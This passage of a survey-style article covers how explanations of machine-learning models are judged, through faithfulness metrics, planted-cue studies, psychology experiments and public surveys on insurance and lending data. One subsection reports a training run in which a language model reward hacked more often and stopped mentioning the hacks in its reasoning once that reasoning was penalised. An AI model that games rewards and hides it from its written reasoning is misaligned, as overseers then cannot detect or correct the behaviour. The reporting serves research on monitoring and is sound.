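A test of faithfulness has to leave human opinion out. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude even the correct answers to the task, because a model's mistakes have reasons too, and an explanation should report them just as accurately. The commonest tests erase words and watch the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues define two:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

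sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the whole text, r is the set of words that the explanation cites, j is the class that the model predicted, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives that class based on the whole text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in this probability when the researcher deletes the cited words, and a large drop means that the words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only the cited words, and a small drop means that they were enough for the prediction. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Either number is negative if the probability rises after the deletion.

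If an explanation scores every word, researchers have to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as cited. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on one cut-off by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the drops in the model's confidence. They also report the result for randomly chosen words, because some models' confidence falls whichever words are deleted.

### A worked example

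Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In its training data, a critic who disliked nearly everything went to the Tuesday screenings, so the model gives heavy weight to the words "Tuesday's" and "screening". It reads this invented review:

"I saw this at Tuesday's screening with friends: dull plot, wooden acting."

A model gives a film review a 0.98 probability of being negative. People mark "dull plot, wooden acting" as the reason. One explanation accurately lists "Tuesday's", "screening" and "dull" as words the model used. Another lists "dull", "plot" and "wooden", which sounds much better but leaves out most of what the model used.

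People marked four words. Only one of the honest explanation's three words is among them, so its precision is 1/3, its recall 1/4 and its F1 0.29. All three of the sensible explanation's words are among them, so its precision is 1, its recall 3/4 and its F1 0.86.

Suppose the probability of "negative" falls to 0.57 when the words in the honest explanation are removed, and to 0.95 when the words in the sensible explanation are removed. When only the honest explanation's words are kept, the probability is 0.97, and when only the sensible explanation's words are kept, it is 0.69.

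| | Token F1 | Best IOU | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest:** "Tuesday's", "screening", "dull" | 0.29 | 0.25 (no match) | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| **Sensible:** "dull", "plot", "wooden" | 0.86 | 0.75 (match) | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A developer who chose between the two explanations by F1 would pick the wrong one and would not know that the model depends on the day of the week.

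The rankings sometimes diverge on real data too. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with *attention*, the weights that a network computes for words as it processes them. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings (0.42, against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores), but LIME was more comprehensive (0.19, against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores). The result was more extreme on the medical trials, where attention scored 0.51 for agreement, against 0.01 for random scores, but deleting the words it ranked highest made no difference to the prediction. The model's poor performance on that task may have contributed.

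LIME ranked first on both agreement and comprehensiveness in two of the seven collections. So one method can do well on both measures, presumably when the model relies on roughly the words that people would choose.

### Why faithfulness measures disagree

An explanation can score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, or the other way round. Suppose a review contains "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word alone is enough to make the model predict "negative". An explanation that cites only "dreadful" has excellent sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is about zero because "unwatchable" remains after "dreadful" is deleted. The opposite can happen when an explanation cites only "not" from the phrase "not good". Deleting "not" overturns the prediction, but "not" by itself gives the model little basis for a prediction.

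Other measures test different properties. *Infidelity* checks whether the attribution scores correctly predict the size of the change in the output:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and f is the model's output. Doubling every score in an explanation leaves the ranking of the words alone, and so leaves comprehensiveness as it was, but infidelity changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such measures and calls them inequivalent. One of them checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a neutral one. Some attribution methods guarantee this by design, so they pass automatically.

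Measures that erase a word or patch also depend on what replaces it. LIME's grey patches, for example, left snow still looking like snow. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that different ways of treating "missing" inputs change both the explanations and the measures that evaluate them. A sentence with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's confidence may be partly due to the gaps themselves.

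*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing one criterion cannot be a neutral decision about measurement, because the criteria disagree. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still justifies using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, citing a 2022 comparison with four other measures in which these two gave better scores to the more faithful explanations and were quick to compute. Using these two is a reasonable default, but it does not settle cases like "dreadful" and "unwatchable", where it helps to report both numbers and look at how the model combines its cues.

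### Whether people can use the explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual test of simulatability, *forward simulation*. Experimenters show people an input and an explanation, hide the model's answer, and ask them to predict it. People don't have to give their opinion of the explanation, so an accurate explanation can score well even if it seems odd. For example, someone who learns that the model calls anything on snow a wolf can predict its answers very accurately while thinking the rule absurd.

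However, an explanation can pass the test by helping people guess the model's answer without giving the reason for it. If a text model encoded its answer in the punctuation it highlighted, as Jacovi and Goldberg feared, people who noticed the code would predict its answers perfectly without learning anything about how it had processed the text.

A more practical test measures how well people do a task with a model's help, such as answering trivia questions, when they do and don't see explanations. This shows whether the explanations are useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking it as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations, reject the others, and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

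### Tests with planted cues

Nobody knows for certain what a large model relied on, so an explanation normally can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a cue in the training data and checking that the model has learned it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the model had to estimate the child's stage of development, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every image from before puberty. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as cues.

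To check whether a model had learned the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% did.

They then compared saliency maps from the faulty and sound models, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the hand X-ray contained the tag, maps from the faulty model resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. So the maps did reveal a visible cue to someone who looked at an X-ray containing it. They were unreliable for the blur, which has no clear outline.

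False alarms were common. Sound models ignored the tag, but their maps still had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of the tag on the hand X-rays, and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

The hardest situation, which is also the usual one, is when the user does not know there is a cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues imitated it by comparing faulty and sound models' maps of pictures without the tag. On the hand X-rays, one method gave similar maps for both kinds of model (0.75), so it would have raised no suspicion. The other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the faulty models' maps did look different. But a hospital with one model has no sound model to compare it with, and the maps cannot highlight the tag because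 it is not in the pictures.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It too compares explanations from models with and without a planted cue, using a score that works across different types of explanation. A program that can examine many models can use such a difference, but a person may not notice it.

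Adebayo and colleagues put that question to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw the outputs of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw saliency maps. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or a chart of how strongly the prediction depended on certain named concepts, and a control group saw no explanation. The researchers warned only some of the participants that the model might use irrelevant cues. The median ratings of the faulty model were:

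| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 4 | 4 |
| **Saliency map** | 3 | 3 |
| **Influential training pictures** | 3 | 3 |
| **Named concepts** | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic, but no group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning. With a warning, only the people who saw named concepts clearly rejected it. Some of the doubt didn't distinguish between the models, since people who saw influential training pictures gave the sound model a 3 as well.

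Even a chart of concepts lists only those that somebody thought to include, so it cannot reveal a cue that nobody has imagined. Adebayo and colleagues add that in earlier tests of text models, the success of attribution methods depended on the task, the planted cue and the data.

Tests that use planted cues also have limits. The ideal map assumes that a faulty model uses only the tag, but the model may well use the bones too, just as the best model in the snow example uses some anatomy. And a pasted tag is much simpler than most of the cues that models learn on their own.

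### The case against plausibility

Jin and colleagues recommend that developers stop using plausibility to evaluate or tune explanation methods, even when the explanations are already reasonably faithful. Their basic objection is that people's reasons are the wrong standard for judging an explanation. They compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which is supposed to show what is there. An explanation method should likewise show the model's decision process, which need not resemble a person's.

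In the film-review example, the accurate explanation scored 0.29 because the model was odd. A bad explanation of a sensible model could get the same F1 score, but a researcher comparing explanation methods will blame the method in both cases. Tuning a model until its explanations look more human may improve the model, as Jin and colleagues accept, but it does not make the explanation method more accurate.

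They also argue that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. In their example, a model has to tell bees from flies, and the heat map highlights some flowers. The map is confusing on its own, but people can understand it if a caption says that the model used the flowers. They may still find the explanation implausible, because flowers are not part of a bee.

Their most serious worry is about *misleading explanations*, by which they mean plausible explanations of wrong predictions. A method that makes every explanation as convincing as possible will make the mistakes convincing too. Jin and colleagues prove that if plausibility has no connection with whether the model is right, a person who relies on it cannot do better than both the model and the person would alone. The reasoning is easiest to see in a simple case. If the model is right in a share A of cases, the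 person in a share H, and the person accepts the model's answer in a share *a* of cases regardless of whether it is right, then

team accuracy = a · A + (1 − a) · H

The team's accuracy is an average of the model's accuracy (A) and the person's accuracy (H), so it can never exceed the larger of them. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and the person accepts the model's answer in half the cases, the team is right 75% of the time. The team would be right 80% of the time if the person always accepted the model's answer.

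Suppose instead that explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong, so the person accepts 95% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the person accepts 760 right answers and rejects 180 answers, some right and some wrong. If the person answers 70% of those 180 cases correctly, that adds 126 right answers, and the team is right 88.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how closely plausibility tracks correctness rather than how high it is. The proof assumes that acceptance depends on the plausibility of the explanation, but people who know something about the subject can also reject a wrong answer because they recognise it as wrong.

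There are two main replies, and Jin and colleagues concede much of both. The first is that people need explanations they can follow, and familiar cues make explanations easier to follow because people already know what to conclude from a wing or a symptom. The flower caption worked only because flowers have a name, and no caption can do the same for an imperceptible signal. The second is that plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness are complementary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) takes this view and holds that no single measure is enough for every task.

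The other reply is that an implausible explanation can expose a fault. If an explanation highlights snow, someone has to find that odd before they think to test the model on huskies in the snow. Jin and colleagues agree that implausible explanations of right answers can help people detect bias or discover something new, so they do not call them misleading. Plausibility then tests the model, but only if the explanation has already passed a test of faithfulness.

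Both sides have more trouble with cues that are odd but reliable. In the snow example, the best model's answer always follows the ground cover, so an accurate explanation looks equally strange whether the answer is right or wrong, and its plausibility can't help a person tell which it is. Someone who rejected every answer based on snow or bare ground would discard nine right answers for each wrong one.

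### Training on the explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may treat this text as an explanation. During training, a model sometimes learns to *reward hack*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed an existing run to estimate what happens when training also acts on the written reasoning and puts pressure on an honest account of bad behaviour.

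In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a reader might have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better.

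In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. But it was one small run, separate from any model Google released, and written reasoning is a different kind of explanation from a saliency map.

The penalty that Ross and colleagues used on the digits with grey squares was different because the network could lower it only by relying less on the squares.

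## Psychology experiments on why people expect a reason to make causal sense

People who find snow an odd reason for calling an animal a wolf are using knowledge that the model lacks. Psychologists studied how such knowledge affects judgment long before saliency maps existed. Most of their experiments did not involve machine learning, so applying their results to explanations of models is an extrapolation.

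### Learning a rule that makes sense

Pazzani (1990), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, showed 88 students pages from a photo album. Each page had a close-up of a small or large balloon, either yellow or purple, and a picture of an adult or a five-year-old child stretching the balloon or dipping it in water. Some students said whether each page was an example of an "alpha", a meaningless label. The others predicted whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon. The two groups' instructions differed in only one line. After each guess, the students turned the page over to see the answer, and they continued until they got six right in a row or had seen fifty pages.

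Half the students in each group had to discover a rule that makes sense for balloons, namely that the answer is "yes" if the person is an adult or has stretched the balloon. For the other half, the answer was "yes" if the balloon was small and yellow. On average, students made their last mistake on these pages:

| Hidden rule | "Is it an alpha?" | "Will it inflate?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult or stretched** | 30.8 | 9.4 |
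| **Small and yellow** | 18.0 | 29.1 |

Thinking about inflation cut the time students needed to learn the sensible rule by more than two thirds. It seems to have slowed students learning the arbitrary rule, but that difference, 11.1 pages, was just below the 11.8 needed for significance in Pazzani's test.

People may also have general expectations about causes. A summary titled *Results of Experiment* reports that people took 3.5 trials to learn that dipping a balloon in water leads to successful inflation, but 7.6 to learn that snapping one's fingers does. Few people know why either should work, but dipping at least affects the balloon. Pazzani (1991), in *A Computational Theory of Learning Causal Relationships*, likewise found that people learn causal relationships faster when the examples fit a general theory of causality.

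Another balloon experiment comes closest to the problem of snow and wolves, because two cues predicted the answer equally well. During training, every yellow balloon appeared with someone stretching it and every purple one with someone dipping it, and only the stretched balloons counted as "yes". Pazzani then swapped the pairings to see which cue the students had learned. Among those predicting inflation, 26 had used the action alone, two had used both cues, and nobody had used colour alone. Among those looking for alphas, 13 had used the action alone, seven both cues, and eight colour alone. These counts add up to 56, although the paper gives 54 participants. The training pages favoured neither cue, so the students' preference for the action must have come from what they knew about balloons.

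The same knowledge affects which properties people look at. In a computer version, 34 students had to click on each property to reveal it, and those predicting inflation were less likely to reveal the colour. They would have been slower to notice if colour had been a stable proxy for something that matters, such as a stiffer brand of balloon.

Pazzani also wrote a program that learns the task from examples, with or without prior beliefs about what makes inflation easier. On average, it needed 18.4 examples with no prior beliefs, 3.9 with two correct beliefs, 15.1 with one correct and one false, and 20.1 with two false. The result with two false beliefs was not significantly worse than with none, so false beliefs did little to slow the program's learning. But the program saw the correct answer after every guess, and someone who reads an explanation of a single prediction usually does not.

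### Probable explanations and causal ones

Learning a rule is not the same as judging an explanation. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, a team that included the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, tested whether people choose the explanation that is most probably true. They told participants about imaginary alien diseases or the ecology of lakes, including how common each cause was and what it led to. The 109 people whose answers they analysed wrote down the single best explanation of an event, such as an alien's illness. The researchers compared these answers with several formal measures of a good explanation, among them:

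- probability: p(h | o)
- relative evidence: p(o | h) / Σ p(o | h′)
- causal effect: log [ p(o | h made true) / p(o) ]

Here o is the observed event, h is the proposed explanation, and the sum runs over all rival explanations h′. The causal measure depends on how much more likely o would become if someone intervened to make h true.

In a story about a disease with a genetic risk factor and a vaccine, 73% of people blamed the risk factor together with the lack of vaccination. The ranking of explanations by how often people gave them correlated at 0.93 with the causal measure, 0.83 with relative evidence and 0.32 with probability. In a more complicated story, all the correlations were weak (0.22, 0.20 and −0.06, in the same order), with 43% of people naming a pair of causes and 40% naming a single cause that was simpler and more likely. When another 165 people rated ready-made explanations,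 the causal measure again matched their rankings best in both stories, though by small margins.

The causal measure shows why snow sounds wrong as an explanation. In the invented example where half the photographs show wolves, finding snow in a picture raises the chance of a wolf from 50% to 90%. Spreading artificial snow under an animal would leave the chance at 50%, so the causal score of snow is log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. But it would change what the model predicts. Snow is therefore a good causal explanation of why the model answered "wolf", but it doesn't explain why the animal is one. A saliency map is meant to explain the model's answer, and people can easily mistake it for a bad explanation of why the animal is a wolf.

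### Accepting the probability but not the verdict

People can also believe a statistic and still refuse to act on it. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked mock jurors to decide a civil case in which a Mrs Prob sues the Blue Bus Company for killing her dog. She saw a bus hit the dog, but she is colour-blind, and the only other company on the road runs grey buses. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an undergraduate thesis (Tripp, 2010), reprints two versions of the evidence. In one, an investigator checks all the buses and finds that the tyre tracks match 80% of the blue ones and 20% of the grey ones. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and records show that the attendant's log is right 80% of the time.

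Jurors in a civil case should find for the plaintiff if the claim is more likely true than not. In *평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향*, a Korean study of the effect by 석 and 김, most jurors who read about the tyre tracks put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at around 80%. Some answered 50%, lowering the average to about 70%. Yet only about 20% of the tyre-track group found the company liable. As Tripp recounts, jurors who read about the attendant gave similar probabilities but were far more likely to find the company liable.

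Wells suggested that evidence affects a verdict only if believing in the defendant's innocence would mean disbelieving the evidence. Anyone who decides that a grey bus hit the dog must conclude that the attendant wrote down the wrong colour, but can still believe the investigator's whole report about the tyres. Later experiments did not support this account. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested several other explanations. According to Tripp, the study found that people accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so jurors were not simply deferring to other people. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent, but direct measures of how easily they could imagine this explained only part of the difference.

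Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether the jurors were wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a ruling in a civil trial, and even for a criminal conviction. Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, argues that probability theory can express the worry about bare statistics, as the question of whether a judgment should consider likelihoods as well as the final probability. Suppose the only evidence were that 80% of the buses on the road are blue. That would be equally true whichever bus hit the dog, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a juror might reasonably want something more closely connected to the accident. This defence of the jurors does not work for the tyre tracks, because they, like the attendant's log entry, are four times as likely if the bus was blue.

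The bus experiments did not test whether the effect carries over to models. If it does, a true explanation could make a prediction less acceptable without changing anyone's estimate of its accuracy. A program that reports "high risk" and is right 80% of the time resembles the attendant, but if it adds that 80% of people with this kind of house number made a claim, it resembles the tyre evidence.

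### What makes a machine-learned rule plausible

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, did use the output of machine learning. They credit the computer scientist Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research on explanation as an important first step, but complain that developers of rule-learning programs usually equate a good explanation with a short one. To test that assumption, Fürnkranz and his colleagues paid online workers to compare pairs of rules that fitted the data about equally well. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom is edible, one because it smells of anise and the other because it has broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores. The workers could understand the rules but didn't know enough to check them. The 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgments about mushrooms, films,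 traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities.

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no relationship. On average, people preferred longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and cities (0.20), and tau was close to zero for the other two subjects. Some of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". Each condition added with "and" narrows a rule, but people may think it widens the rule, as "friends and colleagues" can include everyone in either group. When the researchers excluded participants who misread "and", the preference vanished for cities (−0.03) and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms.

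Other workers rated how relevant each single condition seemed, such as whether an Academy Award nomination points to a good film. For cities and films, people tended to prefer rules whose conditions seemed more relevant. The rating of a rule's most relevant condition predicted this preference better than the average rating of its conditions, with a tau of 0.31 for cities and 0.22 for films, so one convincing condition may be enough to make people accept a rule that also contains odd ones. Perceived relevance made no difference for traffic accidents, but for mushrooms people tended to prefer the rule whose conditions were less relevant on average, perhaps because the longer rules they liked included more conditions that seemed irrelevant.

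People also expect the conditions in a rule to fit together. In earlier work by Paulheim, one rule predicted a high quality of life in cities that were European capitals of culture and had many book publishers. People tended to trust it more than a rule that replaced the second condition with many airlines being founded there. Programs can favour coherent rules without losing much accuracy when many combinations of cues divide the data in the same way. This resembles the Rashomon argument for choosing a sensible model and has the same limit.

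Statistics can also make a rule more plausible. In one pair of rules predicting that a film is bad, the first applied to all English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 (52%), while the second applied only to those released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). Workers shown such figures preferred rules with higher percentages (tau 0.24) and ignored the number of films behind them (tau −0.08). A developer could therefore make an odd rule more acceptable by publishing its success rate, even if that rate is based on very few cases.

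These correlations are modest and come from a few small sets of rules, and none of the participants were experts. The researchers do mention an older study in which doctors rejected learned rules for being too short.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Irrelevant information sometimes makes an explanation seem better, which is surprising if people want reasons to be relevant. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) described psychological phenomena to participants, including 81 novices in the first of three experiments, and asked how satisfying they found various explanations. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism, bad ones restated the finding in other words, and each came with or without superfluous neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*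 notes that the added material mostly restated facts from the description in terms of the brain.

*Idea Technology and Ideology*, which reviews these studies, reports that non-experts found explanations significantly more satisfying when they included neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. Experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse. People who compared two explanations directly could usually pick the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

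The effect may be fragile. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it had largely failed. In their two experiments, people found the same neuroscience study sound and persuasive when its result agreed with their existing beliefs, and criticised it when it did not.

The neuroscience and the snow are irrelevant in different senses. The neuroscience added nothing to the logic of the explanation, but it seemed relevant because people know that the brain produces behaviour. Snow does help to predict the label, but it seems irrelevant because it does not produce wolves. In both cases people judge by whether the information looks like part of a mechanism. The neuroscience was also added to another explanation, whereas an odd cue is often the main content of an honest explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues' finding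 about the single most relevant condition suggests that this difference matters, since people may overlook snow in a list that also includes the animal's muzzle and ears. This account fits the results, but none of these experiments varied both factors together.

### Whether the suspicion is rational

An odd cue can be good evidence of a fault without proving one. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious fault, such as reliance on a shortcut, and that explanations reveal an odd cue in 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

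| | Odd cue | No odd cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 120 | 80 |
| **Sound** | 80 | 720 |

Of the 200 models with an odd cue, 120 are faulty, so seeing one raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 60%. In terms of odds,

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.1) = 1.5, or three to two in favour of a fault.

With these numbers, people are right to be suspicious, even if they cannot say what is wrong. Some suspicion is still justified when every cue looks sensible, because 80 of the other 800 models (10%) are also faulty.

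The conclusion depends mainly on how often sound models use odd cues. If half of them do, seeing an odd cue raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 23%. That rate may be closer to the truth for image classifiers, since Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training makes them use patterns that people cannot see. Someone who knows little about a subject will also find many sound cues odd, so their surprise is weaker evidence of a fault than that of someone who knows it well. Faults may also be rarer than assumed, and if only 2% of models are faulty, an odd cue raises the chance to just 11%.

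People can also stay suspicious of a model after new evidence should have reassured them. Suppose the developer tests the model under changed conditions, and 90% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones pass, whether or not they use an odd cue. Of the 200 models with an odd cue, 72 sound and 24 faulty ones pass, so the chance that a passing model is faulty is 25%, down from 60% before the test. A person who still puts it at 60% is ignoring the test. A high score on more data of the original kind would not justify lowering the estimate this much.

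Even if a model is probably faulty, a particular answer from it can still be likely to be right. If a model with an odd cue has a 60% chance of being faulty, and faulty models are right 70% of the time and sound ones 90%, it will be right 78% of the time on average. Someone who would be right 75% of the time without help should have the model tested, but would make slightly fewer mistakes by following it in the meantime.

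## Surveys on which data people accept as a basis for prices and loans

Someone who pays more for insurance because of an odd piece of data may object even if the prediction is accurate. The data may seem unrelated to the risk, but it may also seem private, impossible to change or unfair to certain groups. Several researchers have tried to tell these objections apart by describing a piece of data to members of the public and asking whether using it is fair.

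### Predictive data that people still reject

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, surveyed 1,095 adults chosen to represent the US population. They read about a car insurer that wanted to predict who would file a claim, and a lender that wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both companies would charge risky customers more or turn them away. Kiviat told the respondents that each company had done a statistical analysis and that, by its account, every kind of data on its list helped to predict the outcome. The respondents then rated 16 kinds of data for each company, from 1 ("very unfair") to 5 ("very fair"). The average ratings were:

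| Car insurance | Rating | Lending | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Rent paid on time | 3.97 |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | Credit score | 3.82 |
| Hard braking, sharp turning | 3.20 | Utility bill paid on time | 3.78 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | Income | 3.58 |
| When a person drives | 2.63 | TV bill paid on time | 3.55 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | Childcare bill paid on time | 3.54 |
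| Where a person drives | 2.58 | Number of past addresses | 2.89 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | Speeding tickets | 2.75 |
| Income | 2.37 | Zip code | 2.37 |
| Renting or owning a home | 2.24 | Smoking | 2.33 |
| Education level | 2.20 | College major | 2.12 |
| Sex | 2.03 | Social media use | 1.99 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | Grocery purchases | 1.97 |
| Race | 1.77 | Sex | 1.94 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | Websites visited | 1.92 |
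| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | Race | 1.86 |

Only three kinds of data scored above the neutral rating of 3 for the insurer, and only six did for the lender. Grocery purchases scored about as low as race, which the law bars these companies from using. Browsing, social media use and shopping came at or near the bottom of both lists, although some scholars had expected people to accept data about behaviour because people choose how they behave.

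The ratings also depended on how the data would be used. Among respondents, 75% thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought it fair for lenders. Credit scores showed the opposite pattern, with 68% approving of their use by lenders and 36% by car insurers. Drivers have the same control over their speeding whoever looks at the record, so a lack of control can't explain the difference. Privacy is harder to rule out, because people may willingly show a lender a credit record that they would rather keep from an insurer.

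The public was divided on some kinds of data. Lenders' use of the number of past addresses was "fair" to 36% of respondents and "unfair" to 37%. A device that records how a person drives was "very fair" to 20% and "very unfair" to 19%.

### Logical links and morally different people

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain three of their ratings. Those who called data fair usually said that the data were related to the outcome. Some referred to the statistics, but far more offered a reason of their own. One was that a person acts the same way in similar situations, so someone who pays the television bill on time will probably repay a loan. Another was character, as when a respondent argued that people who are responsible with credit will be responsible drivers. Character can connect things that have little else in common, and Kiviat thinks this is how some people came to accept speeding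 tickets as evidence about loans.

People who called data unfair sometimes denied that it had any connection to the outcome it was used to predict, but their main complaint was that it grouped together people who differ morally. For example, a count of five past addresses doesn't distinguish someone who was evicted repeatedly from someone who moved for military postings. One respondent wrote of night drivers that "a person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". People raised privacy less often.

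Kiviat argues that people do not object to group averages as such. Data on hard braking also group reckless drivers with those who braked to avoid an accident, but respondents only occasionally complained about this. Half of them thought it fair for insurers to use data on braking, turning and acceleration, while about 30% thought the same of data on when or where a person drives, although a device in the car collects all of these data.

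This complaint differs from the one about snow and wolves because a person who objects to counting addresses can easily see why frequent moves might go with missed payments. The person objects on behalf of those who moved for good reasons. Kiviat suggests that people have no similar explanation in mind for grocery purchases. That is a guess, because the questions about reasons covered only addresses, credit scores, two kinds of driving data and three household bills. Nobody had to explain a rating for groceries or websites, so the survey provides the least information about the data that seem most irrelevant.

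### House numbers, car colours and steps

Some Dutch insurers charged more when a house number included a letter, which is a purer case of a cue with no evident reason behind it. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults about this practice and others, some real and some invented. The sample was varied but not fully representative. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each practice was fair, was logical, and let the policyholder influence the premium. In the table below, the step counter row concerns a life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, and the other rows concern car insurance.

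| Basis for the premium | Fair | Logical | Can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracker in the car** | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.69 |
| **Price of the car** | 3.17 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| **Age** | 2.76 | 2.98 | 2.35 |
| **Maximum speed of the car** | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.61 |
| **Size of town** | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.22 |
| **Postcode** | 2.14 | 2.26 | 2.16 |
| **Step counter** | 2.07 | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| **Gender** | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
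| **Colour of the car** | 1.62 | 1.53 | 2.22 |
| **Letter in the house number** | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.76 |
| **Odd or even house number** | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.66 |

Comparing age with car colour helps to separate objections to irrelevant data from objections to data people can't control. Respondents thought that policyholders had little influence over either, but they found age far more logical and rated it more than a point fairer. They also thought the step counter was less fair than age, even though they felt they had more influence over it. Both objections apply to house numbers, since hardly anyone would move house for a cheaper premium.

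The logic rating measures more than whether people see a connection. Some people apparently call a practice illogical because they disapprove of it. In a further question, a life insurer charged poorer people more because they die younger and so pay premiums for fewer years. Respondents rated this 2.46 for logic and 2.19 for fairness. When the researchers described the practice again and added that people with a migration background would pay more on average as a result, the ratings fell to 2.16 and 1.99, although the insurer's reason had not changed.

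The main statistical result of the survey by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues was that perceived logic accounted for 84% of the variation in perceived fairness, and perceived influence for 54%. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because some of it must come from overlap between the questions about logic and fairness. The researchers also analysed logic and influence separately, so the figures do not show how much logic would matter among people who felt they had equal influence.

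The Dutch respondents were told that the insurer sets premiums by predicting claims, but not that house numbers help to predict them, so some may have thought the premiums inaccurate. Kiviat's respondents, who were told that the data were predictive, were a little more lenient about postcodes (2.58, against 2.14 in the Netherlands) and sex (2.03 against 1.73). That information may explain the difference, but the surveys also differed in country and wording.

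### Relevance against privacy, choice and causation

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured several objections at once in a survey of 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that helps some US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that the program relies on. They also rated each kind on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable or private, whether the defendant could change it by choice, and whether it could cause a breach of bail.

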